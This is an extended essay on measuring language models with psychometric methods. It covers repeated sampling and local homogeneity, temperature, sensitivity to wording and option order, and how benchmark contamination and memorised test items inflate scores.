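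Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, analysed the answers of 100 people who solved the same 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. On a scale of how much two sets of answers differ, one person's two sessions were about 9.0 apart, while sessions by two different people were about 11.5 apart. People therefore have fairly stable patterns of answers but still change many of them. Performance often improved in the second session, although nobody had received feedback. Because some of the changes come from learning, a second session isn't the independent repetition that Lord and Novick imagined.

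### Two readings of the same curve

*On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two interpretations of the probability of success in IRT. It can be one respondent's own chance of success (the "stochastic subject" interpretation) or the proportion of respondents at a given ability who succeed (the random sampling interpretation). *Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter in Lord and Novick's textbook, allows either by defining the probability in "a persons or in a persons-by-replications space".

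Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of John, whose ability corresponds to a 70 per cent chance of answering an item correctly. If the chance is John's own, he would succeed about 70 times if he were asked the item 100 times and his memory of it were erased after each attempt. If the chance instead comes from randomly sampling people with John's ability, 70 per cent of them would always succeed and 30 per cent would always fail, and John would belong to one of those two groups.

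Consider two large populations of AI models, all with the same ability. In the split population, half the models always answer a question correctly and half always fail. In the coin-toss population, every model answers it correctly half the time. An analyst draws 100 models at random from each population and asks them the question twice, in separate sessions. These are the expected results.

| | Split population | Coin-toss population |
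|---|---|---|
| Right in round one | 50 | 50 |
| Right in both rounds | 50 | 25 |
| Right in only one round | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong in both rounds | 50 | 25 |

The first round gives the same data for both populations, and adding more items to it doesn't help. If the models that always succeed on one item are no more likely than the rest to succeed on the next, each of the four patterns of answers to two items will appear in a quarter of the split population, just as in the coin-toss population. The second round separates them because models from the split population never change their answers.

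Most real populations probably lie somewhere in between. If the models' own chances of success have an average of p and a variance of v, the expected share of models whose two answers differ is

2 × [p(1 − p) − v]

Suppose half of all answers are right and 40 of the 100 models change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Then v is 0.05, while the total variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), or 0.25. Lasting differences between models therefore account for 20 per cent of the variance, and variation within models accounts for the other 80 per cent.

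The distinction matters when deciding whether to let a model try again. A model in the coin-toss population has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, while in the split population a second attempt does not raise the chance of success.

If everybody with John's ability has the same 70 per cent chance, Holland's two readings give the same number. Psychometricians call this assumption local homogeneity. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof by Ellis and Van den Wollenberg that local homogeneity doesn't follow from the measurement model's other assumptions, and they consider it untestable in people because a test would require the brainwashing.

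Evaluators can test local homogeneity on language models. If it holds, and an item's curve gives models of a certain ability a 70 per cent chance of success, each of those models should get about 14 right out of 20 fresh answers, and usually between 10 and 18. If the population is instead split between models that always answer correctly and models that never do, 70 per cent of them will get all 20 right and the rest will get none. Hu and colleagues collected 20 answers per item from each model, which is suitable data for this test, but they used them to test monotonicity.

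### What a fresh session supplies

A language model has no memory of an earlier session unless the evaluator provides one, so starting a fresh session has the same effect as the brainwashing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* describes repeated queries with the same prompt and sampling settings as approximately independent, but warns that separate sessions don't guarantee independence. For instance, a provider might update the model partway through the test, which would affect all later answers.

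The answers are independent draws from a distribution, but the evaluator's settings partly determine that distribution. One setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely option. In between, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 60 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 per cent, and a temperature of 0 raises it to 100 per cent.

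Temperature can therefore determine which of Holland's readings fits. Suppose half the models give the right option 60 per cent and half give it 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, a model's two answers will differ 48 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the coin-toss population. At 0, the same models form a perfectly split population. (The calculation applies to models that answer immediately. When a model reasons first, temperature also affects each step of the reasoning, so its effect on the final answer is harder to predict.)

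*Joint Estimation* compares results for 22 models on MMLU questions under two protocols, and the results suggest that the choice of protocol affects measured ability. One protocol recorded the probability that a model gave to the right option, while the other recorded whether its answer at temperature 0 was right. Ability estimates for the same models tended to be higher with the temperature-0 results. Taking each model's most likely option as its answer brought average accuracy under the first protocol much closer to the temperature-0 results. Prompts and model versions also differed between the protocols, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

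The reasoning budget and the system prompt (standing instructions given before the question) can also change the distribution. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) argues for comparing complete configurations, which include the model's instructions, memory, tools and surrounding software. A complete configuration is also the best definition of a respondent for IRT, because a model has no single chance of success until all of these are fixed. The evaluator should choose the configuration that people will use. Even with the configuration fixed, 20 samples under one prompt don't show how the answers would change if the question were reworded.

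### Why more answers are not more models

Repeated answers give a better estimate of one model's chance of success, but item difficulty also depends on how models differ. If an analyst collects R answers from each of N models, the standard error of the item's average success rate is

√( v / N + [p(1 − p) − v] / (N × R) )

More answers shrink only the second term. The table uses the population in which 40 per cent of models change their answer, so p is 0.5 and v is 0.05.

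| Models | Answers from each | Total answers | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

An analyst who treated 20 answers from each of 50 models as answers from 1,000 respondents would report a standard error of 1.6 points instead of the true 3.5. In the split population, repeated answers would not reduce the standard error, which would stay at 7.1 points.

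Tieman and Markou avoid this mistake in their study of whether pairs of models make the same errors. Each of 38 models answered every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. To measure uncertainty, they repeatedly sampled 38 models from the list with replacement and recalculated the results, rather than treating the pairs of answers as independent evidence.

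### How much answers vary between runs

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared variation between runs of a model with variation between people. CogGym is a collection of 258 published experiments on common-sense reasoning, many of which ask for judgements with no right answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. At a temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 varied 72 per cent as much as those of human participants. The figure was 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 per cent for Gemma 4 and 10 per cent for Claude Opus.

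The figures show that sampling one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for surveying a population. They don't show that models are more consistent than people, because they compare one model's repeated answers with single answers from many people. The variation in those single answers combines lasting differences between people with each person's own inconsistency. A fair comparison of consistency would need people who could answer the same question repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

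More runs don't bring a model's average answers closer to the human averages. Wu and colleagues found no improvement when they increased the number of runs of Gemma 4 from 5 to 50. In one experiment, participants saw three numbers produced by an unknown program, 15, 39 and 35, and judged whether it was likely to produce 41 too. Only two of the 11 participants thought so, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 answered yes in all ten runs, because all four numbers are odd.

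The average can also hide two different kinds of answer. In another experiment, pirates walk past a treasure map without picking it up, and the participant rates from 0 to 100 how much the pirates already knew about where the treasure was. In some runs Gemini recognised that the pirates had ignored the map and answered 80 to 85. In others it answered 20 to 30, so an average of about 50 would describe neither set of answers.

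In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) described the country, circumstances and values of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, and asked the models to answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The descriptions accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in the real people's answers. When the models answered repeatedly as the same person, the variance in their answers was only 12 per cent of the variance the descriptions left unexplained, or about 10 per cent of the total human variance.

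Rerunning the prompt therefore doesn't restore the variety among people who share a description. Here too, each person's answer to a question appears only once in the data, so the human remainder combines lasting differences between people with momentary inconsistency. Even if the run-to-run variation had been as large as the human remainder, it would have been the wrong kind of variation for simulating people with stable opinions.

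### Fitting probabilities instead of answers

When a model provides the probability of each answer option, the analyst doesn't need to estimate its chance of success from repeated answers. *Joint Estimation* fits a 2PL to these probabilities and to ordinary right-or-wrong answers together. The expected result for a respondent on an item, μ, is the usual 2PL probability of success. The observed result, q, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, or the probability that the model gave to the right option. The analyst chooses the abilities and item parameters that minimise the sum, over all results, of

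−[q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)]

For right-or-wrong answers, this is the usual maximum-likelihood method. For probabilities, the expression is smallest when the predicted value μ equals q, the probability the model gives the right option. If q is 0.8, it raises the model's estimated ability when μ is below 0.8 and lowers it when μ is above 0.8, whereas an answer scored simply as right always raises the estimate. Statisticians call this a fractional-response model because q can be a fraction.

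Using a test-taker's probability of success on each item, instead of a single right-or-wrong answer, reduces noise. In a simulation with 100 respondents giving right-or-wrong answers to 100 items, adding 50 respondents with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong respondents to a group with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method weights all results equally even though right-or-wrong answers are noisier. The ability estimates of the original respondents changed little in either case.

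These gains depend on local homogeneity, which the simulation assumes. The simulation centres every respondent's probabilities on the curve's value and makes them less variable than right-or-wrong answers. In a split population, each model's probability would be 0 or 1, so recording it would be no better than recording one answer. In the population with a v of 0.05, an exact probability from each of the 50 models would give a standard error of 3.2 points, the same as unlimited answers, but it couldn't replace a larger sample of models.

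Some providers don't release the probabilities this method needs, and a model that reasons before answering has no immediate probability for the final option. In these cases, the analyst can instead use the share of right answers over several runs.

### Structure between models and within one

Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up will probably make more. Speed and accuracy are therefore positively correlated between people but negatively correlated within each person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued that this problem applies to psychological measurement in general, because a factor found in the differences between people need not exist within any of them. The structure found between people is sure to match the structure within each person only if everyone varies over time in the same way and that pattern is stable.

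Borsboom and colleagues similarly argue that differences in a latent variable such as intelligence may cause differences in test scores between people, even if a standard measurement model can't show that intelligence caused any one person's answer. The philosopher Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it also has effects within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom credits the objection with clarifying how strong these models' assumptions are.

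To look for a factor within one person, a psychologist would test that person on many days and correlate the items across days. The items may correlate because the person does worse on most of them when tired. When a language model is tested in fresh sessions with the same prompt and settings, its answers to different items are independent, so the correlations across repetitions will be close to zero. A general factor found between models will therefore be absent within any one model under these conditions, but only because nothing that affects several items was allowed to vary.

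A more informative test would vary something that applies to all the items at once. An evaluator could give one model 100 different system prompts, collect 20 fresh answers to each item under each prompt, and correlate the items' success rates across prompts. The evaluator would then compare these correlations with those between the same items across 100 different models. History and arithmetic scores might correlate strongly across models because larger models are better at both, but they might barely correlate within one model if a prompt that encourages longer reasoning helps only with arithmetic. In that case, the general factor would be useful for choosing between models but not for predicting how a new prompt would affect a model's scores.

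None of the studies here that sampled models repeatedly reports such a test. Suchecki and Florès come closest, because they correlated answers to the 15 attitude questions across thousands of personas given to the same model. The simulated answers had an effective dimensionality of about 5, compared with nearly 10 for real people's answers. But this compares variation within a model to variation between people, and testing Molenaar's argument would require many different models to answer the same questions.

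## Is a reworded question still the same question?

An exam board may print two versions of an exam, with the answer options reordered or a person in a question renamed from Sam to Tom. It normally treats both versions of a question as one item with one difficulty, unless the results show otherwise. Psychometricians check this by correlating people's scores on the two versions, and they call the correlation parallel-forms reliability. Even people sometimes answer the two versions differently. *GYROval* cites survey research in which people favoured the first options when they read a list and the last options when they heard it.

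Language models need more checking, because every character of the prompt is part of the model's input, including spaces and labels that people ignore.

### Moving the right answer

Early studies found large effects of option order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 per cent, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026). Li, Li and colleagues tested newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) by moving the right answer to every MMLU question to A, then to B, C and D. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

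| Model | Immediate answer | Immediate answer after five examples | Told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before answering reduces the gap for most models, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when told to think step by step.

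An ordinary benchmark spreads the right answers across the letters, so these gaps mostly cancel out in the total score. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer options on a law school admission test. This changed the result on 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of items for leading models and 25 to 30 per cent for small ones, but the small models gained about as many marks as they lost.

The difficulty of a single item is more sensitive to where the correct answer appears. Suppose the models used for calibration are all biased towards the same letter, and 84 per cent of them solve an item when that letter is correct but only 76 per cent when another letter is. If the models have equal ability, moving the correct answer away from the favoured letter would raise the item's Rasch difficulty by about 0.5 logits. Models are often biased towards different letters, which would reduce the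 shift.

### Changing names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. The researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

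*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models. Its analysis gave each template its own baseline difficulty, so that 50 versions of one question didn't count as 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a significant change in accuracy. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after controlling for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. But with only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

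Stronger models show a similar contrast on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that renaming the variables lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Rewriting the mathematical core of the problems lowered o3's accuracy from 51.5 to 38.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.4 to 63.5.

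Changing a name in an item leaves it almost unchanged, but changing its numbers can make it harder. People also find 4,837 × 296 harder than 20 × 30, so a drop in models' accuracy when the numbers change isn't by itself evidence that models are unusually sensitive to wording.

### How much does rewording matter?

Researchers disagree most about rewordings that keep the answer the same. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found very large swings. They used one language model to reword 1,500 problems from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of hard mathematics problems, and another to check that the answer hadn't changed. About 20 rewordings per problem passed the check. Eight open-weight models answered each version once at temperature 0, which largely removes variation between runs of the same prompt. A further model marked the answers.

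Worst-case accuracy counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it, and best-case accuracy counts it as solved if the model solves at least one. The gap between the two averaged 74.7 percentage points. The model Phi-4 scored 93.4 per cent on GSM8K with the original wording, 38.2 per cent in the worst case and 99.2 per cent in the best.

These extremes are a poor guide to typical performance. If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of solving each of 20 versions of a problem, it will solve all 20 for only about 36 per cent of problems, even though its average accuracy is 95 per cent.

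Some rewordings lowered average accuracy, though. Restating a problem in the style of a computer program made 41 per cent of right answers wrong and 22 per cent of wrong answers right. With average accuracy in the study at about 59 per cent, that implies a net loss of roughly 16 points. Splitting a problem into smaller questions made 49 per cent of right answers wrong, but some of these versions may no longer have been the same problem. One example asked for the total thickness of four books, and Phi-4 replied that there wasn't enough information. The abridged version in the paper gives none of the thicknesses, and if the full version omitted them too, Phi-4 was right. No person checked the rewordings or the marking.

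In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

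Model rankings became more stable too. For four open-weight models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH, where the fixed scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. People marked 600 answers from each benchmark and largely agreed with the judge.

Rigid scoring can't explain the swings in *The Wording Effect*, because that study also used a language model as judge. The two studies mostly measured different things. *Flaw or Artifact?* changed the instructions and looked at total scores, while *The Wording Effect* changed the questions and looked at extremes. Even in the human-marked sample from *Flaw or Artifact?*, 27 per cent of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, so individual answers can vary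 often while the total score barely changes.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found the same combination in a larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and tested 34 models. On average, models changed their answer between wordings on 15 to 30 per cent of questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. The scoring may have exaggerated some of the changes, because it used only the most probable next piece of text. Six models had an average score of 24 per cent, about what they would get by always choosing the same option.

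*Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, has the most useful results for recent models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
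| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5, and damaged text did more harm. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases, but that count includes cases where two nearly equal models swapped places.

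Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in each model's right and wrong answers came from differences between questions and how much came from their wording. If a model solves every version of half the questions and no version of the rest, all the variance comes from the questions. If it solves half the versions of every question, all of it comes from the wording. Wording accounted for about half the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

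### One item per wording, or one per family

An analyst can treat each wording of a question as a separate item with its own difficulty and discrimination. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study that did this for variants of a prompt. This method shows which wordings are hard, but it makes the paraphrases of each question a group of dependent items. If 100 questions have ten wordings each, and answers within a group correlate at 0.5, the 1,000 items provide only about as much information as 182 independent ones.

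Alternatively, we can treat an item as a family of wordings and define success as the average across them. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with translations, giving each question one difficulty across all languages but letting a model's ability vary by language. Human testing offers a precedent in questions written by software. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes statistical models that treat each item's parameters as draws from a common distribution.

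Averaging over a question's wordings flattens the curve that relates ability to the chance of success. Suppose a question has two wordings with difficulties of −2 and 2, both with a discrimination of 1. A model with an ability of 0 succeeds on 88 per cent of attempts at one and 12 per cent at the other, or 50 per cent on average. For a model with an ability of 1, the average rises only to 61 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for a single item of difficulty 0. The two wordings averaged together separate models less well than either wording does near its own difficulty.

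The family approach suits claims about how well a model will answer questions that people ask in their own words. But someone has to decide which wordings belong to the family and how often each one occurs, and those decisions change which ability is being measured.

### Estimating capability across wordings

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, develop the family approach into a general framework for inferring capability. They argue that an evaluator should first state what capability means and how it produces answers, and then choose a method of estimating it. For accuracy, their theory is

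score on question i = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's average success over all natural wordings of the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the particular wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. By assumption, the wording effects average zero over all natural wordings. A benchmark with one wording can't separate the first two terms, because adding 5 points to θᵢ and subtracting 5 from s(xᵢ) leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Adding more questions doesn't necessarily help, because if they are all in one style, the wording effects may all raise scores or all lower them.

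The remedy is to generate many wordings of each question and average the scores. Jo and Wilson compared these averages with the original scores for seven small models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 comparisons, the original score was systematically too high or too low, by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied between models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini also showed some bias, of at most 8 points, on a film recommendation task and on GPQA.

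A clustered bootstrap, as implemented in the library *evalci*, estimates the margin of error on the accuracy by resampling whole groups of items. Each group is one question with all its wordings. For each resample, the method averages each question's score over its wordings, then averages those scores over the questions. After many resamples, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval.

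Their other method is an adaptive test that estimates ability with a 2PL, to which they add the wording effect. It needs item parameters estimated in advance from other models, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose the unused question that is most informative at the current ability estimate. For m wordings, the information is m × a² × P(1 − P).
2. Ask the model all m wordings and average the scores.
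3. Raise the ability estimate if the model did better than predicted, or lower it if it did worse.
4. Stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

With 20 wordings per question, the test needed only 4 to 27 per cent of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those of the full benchmark. This may overstate the saving, because the formula treats the 20 wordings as independent evidence about ability. One model may know a fact that an equally able model doesn't, and that would affect its answers to every wording. If the residual correlation between wordings were 0.5, the true standard error would be about three times the calculated one. The clustered bootstrap doesn't have this problem.

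### How many wordings are enough?

Generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, divides the variance in scores among sources such as raters, items and occasions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it with AI systems as the things being measured. Suppose the variance of models' true average scores is 4, a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The model-by-wording variance, which describes how much each wording helps some models more than others, is 2. If every model answers the same n randomly chosen wordings, and other errors are negligible, the reliability of differences between models is

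4 / (4 + 2/n)

| Wordings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

A wording that lowers every model's score by 3 points doesn't change the formula's result, because the differences between models stay the same. It would still matter to someone measuring one model's accuracy. Much of the effect of wording may be shared across models in this way, since the types of rewording that lowered scores most in *The Wording Effect* were largely the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.77.

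Averaging works when wordings help different models at random, but not when they all favour the same kind of model. Suppose one language model writes all ten paraphrases, and its style suits some models better than others. If this shared advantage makes up half of the model-by-wording variance, averaging reduces only the other half. Reliability with ten wordings is then 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.1), or 0.78, and more paraphrases from the same source can't raise it above 0.80. The analyst wouldn't notice, because scores from the ten wordings would agree with one another and the estimated reliability would be 0.98.

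The ranking of models may depend on who or what reworded the questions. Romanou and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to write their paraphrases, warn that such text may be easier for models because it is more standardised, or because models do better on text written by models. Jo and Wilson used GPT-4.1 mini to reword GPQA questions and then tested the same model on them. An analyst could check whether the source affects the ranking by using wordings from several models and from people.

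### What a single prompt can support

A difficulty estimated from one prompt is specific to that prompt's wording, layout and scoring method. It can support a ranking of models that all answered that prompt, if the gaps between them are large. In the example above, the difference between two models varies with a standard deviation of 2 points when only the wording changes. A 1-point lead could easily reverse under another wording, but a 6-point lead probably wouldn't.

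Single-prompt estimates are weaker evidence about individual items. If rewording typically shifts an item's difficulty by 0.5 units, a gap of 0.3 between two items may reflect only their wording. These shifts largely cancel out over many items if they are unrelated, but that is doubtful when all the items share a template. An adaptive test should therefore use the prompt format it was calibrated with, or recalibrate a sample of items in the new format first.

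## What happens when a model has already seen the questions?

People taking exams also sometimes see the questions in advance. A test-preparation company once sent people to memorise questions from the 1994 GRE, and in 1997 the US National Board of Medical Examiners withheld the scores of more than 20,000 medical students because some might have already seen the exam. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2016) describes both cases.

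### How exam boards handle leaked questions

Testing boards keep questions in secure banks and limit how often each one appears. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Liu, Han and Li, 2019) describes a common rule that no more than a set share of test takers, such as 20 per cent, may see any one item. The paper also analyses data from a large testing programme that had 2,905 items and changed its item pool every ten days. Because an adaptive test matches items to ability, the success rate on each item should stay roughly constant. If it rises over time, the item may have leaked, and the board can retire it.

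Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a leak using the real answers of 920 applicants to the HAM-Nat, a medical admission test. They treated 10 per cent of the applicants as having seen 11 of the 80 questions, and marked 90 per cent of those applicants' answers to the 11 questions as correct. The leaked questions became easier, discriminated less between strong and weak applicants, and showed stronger residual correlations. An index combining the three changes identified all 11 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other questions. It was less reliable when fewer than 5 per cent of applicants had seen the questions.

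Another approach is to identify the people who had prior knowledge of the questions. Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy*, estimated each student's ability separately for new and reused questions, and flagged students who did suspiciously well on the reused ones. They estimated that 1.2 to 3.7 per cent of students in six anatomy exams had prior knowledge.

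These methods need an uncontaminated baseline, such as new questions, earlier results or a majority of honest test takers. People who evaluate AI systems often have none of these.

### Why exposure is harder to trace in models

Many benchmarks are freely available online, and developers seldom publish their training data, so evaluators usually don't know which items a model has seen. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists several forms of exposure, including exact copies of an item, paraphrases, the document the item came from, and later discussions of the benchmark. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that fragments of solutions and discussions may remain even if a developer removes every exact copy.

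OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, which was in the public release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three developers, and all of them reproduced the original fix or exact problem details for some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

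Researchers can rarely compare models that have seen a benchmark's questions with models that haven't. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the dates of 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough to have seen the questions.

### A formula for memorised answers

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of a benchmark's items and always answers those correctly. On the rest, its chance of success is P(θ), as given by the item response function. If the memorised items are otherwise as hard as the rest, the expected success rate is

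m + (1 − m)P(θ)

A model that could solve 40 per cent of a test's items unaided scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 per cent if it has memorised half the test. The same exposure would raise a model from 90 per cent to only 95, so weaker models gain more. A model may store an item without using that memory to answer it, so the memorised share should include only items the model answers correctly from memory.

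The formula looks like the three-parameter model, with m in place of the guessing floor c. But each item's c is the same for every respondent, while m differs between models. That difference affects every assumption behind item response theory.

Exposure acts as a second dimension alongside ability. A model with an unaided success rate of 70 per cent and no memorised items gets the same score as the model above. On new questions of the same kind, it will still score 70 per cent, but the exposed model will score 40. No single value of θ can predict both of the exposed model's scores.

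Leaks can also make answers to different items dependent, even among models of equal ability. Suppose these models each have a 40 per cent chance of answering an item correctly without having seen it, but half of them have memorised a whole set of leaked items and the other half have seen none of it. Overall, 70 per cent answer each leaked item correctly and 58 per cent answer any two correctly, compared with 49 per cent under independence, which gives a residual correlation of 0.43. If each model had instead memorised its own random half of the items, the answers would remain independent, because knowing whether a model had memorised one item would not help predict whether it had memorised another.

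Monotonicity fails when weaker models have had more exposure to the questions. A model with an ability of −1 that has memorised an item will always answer it correctly, while a model with an ability of 1 that hasn't seen it may succeed only 73 per cent of the time. A wrong answer key can produce a similar pattern. *CoEval* (2026) deliberately produced such a reversal by training a small Qwen model to memorise 200 public science questions. The Qwen model scored 100 per cent on those questions, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5 per cent. On 100 new questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81 per cent and the Qwen model scored 74 per cent.

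Finally, a leaked item appears easier over time as its answer spreads. Liu and colleagues use the same formula for a single item, with m as the share of test takers who know its answer. In their simulations, this share grows as 1 − exp(−λt), where t is the time since the leak and λ is how fast it spreads. If λ is 0.1 per month, 70 per cent of test takers will know the answer after a year. An item that half of them could solve unaided will then have an 85 per cent success rate, and its Rasch difficulty will appear to fall by about 1.7 units. Later AI models are also usually more able, so a rising success rate alone doesn't show whether an item has leaked.

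### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers direct evidence of memorisation. The researchers gave four base models (models that have not been trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as recited only if the complete question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original.

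ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96 per cent of HumanEval and 80 per cent of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9 and 0.8 per cent, respectively. When the researchers gave no credit for recited items, ERNIE fell from first to last among the four models in average score across 20 benchmarks.

That rule is harsh because it assumes that a model could not have solved any of the recited items unaided. The last column gives ERNIE's published scores on the items it didn't recite.

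| Benchmark | Items recited | Original score | Score without credit for recited items | Success on recited items | Success on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85% | 99% | 14% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 91% | 17% | 92% | 86% |

If the other GSM8K items were clean and equally hard, memorisation would have raised the score by only about 5 points, from 86 to 91. The true effect could be larger, because a model may have memorised an answer even if it can't recite the whole item. The size of the inflation is therefore quite uncertain, although the recitations prove that the test was in the training data.

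### Freshly written twins

Evaluators can estimate score inflation by writing new questions that match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM1k, their set of 1,205 problems written by people, matches the original in the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People trying to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was not noticeably harder.

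Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The leading models may have memorised just as much, because memorisation adds less to a score that is already high. If a model scores s on the old items and p on the new ones, the share of old items it has memorised is m = (s − p) / (1 − p). A model that scores 56 per cent on the old items and 50 per cent on the new ones has an m of 0.12. With the same m, a model that scores 95 per cent on the new items would score only 95.6 per cent on the old ones, a difference too small to detect with 1,205 problems.

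Researchers can take new problems from annual competitions instead of writing their own. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, using human results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than the human results would predict, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

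Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so for a model that scores around 60 per cent, the difference between two years has a standard error of about 13 points. All the models also faced the same problems, so many would show a gap if the 2025 set happened to be harder for models than for people. The 40-point outlier is stronger evidence, since shared difficulty can't explain why one model differs so much from the rest.

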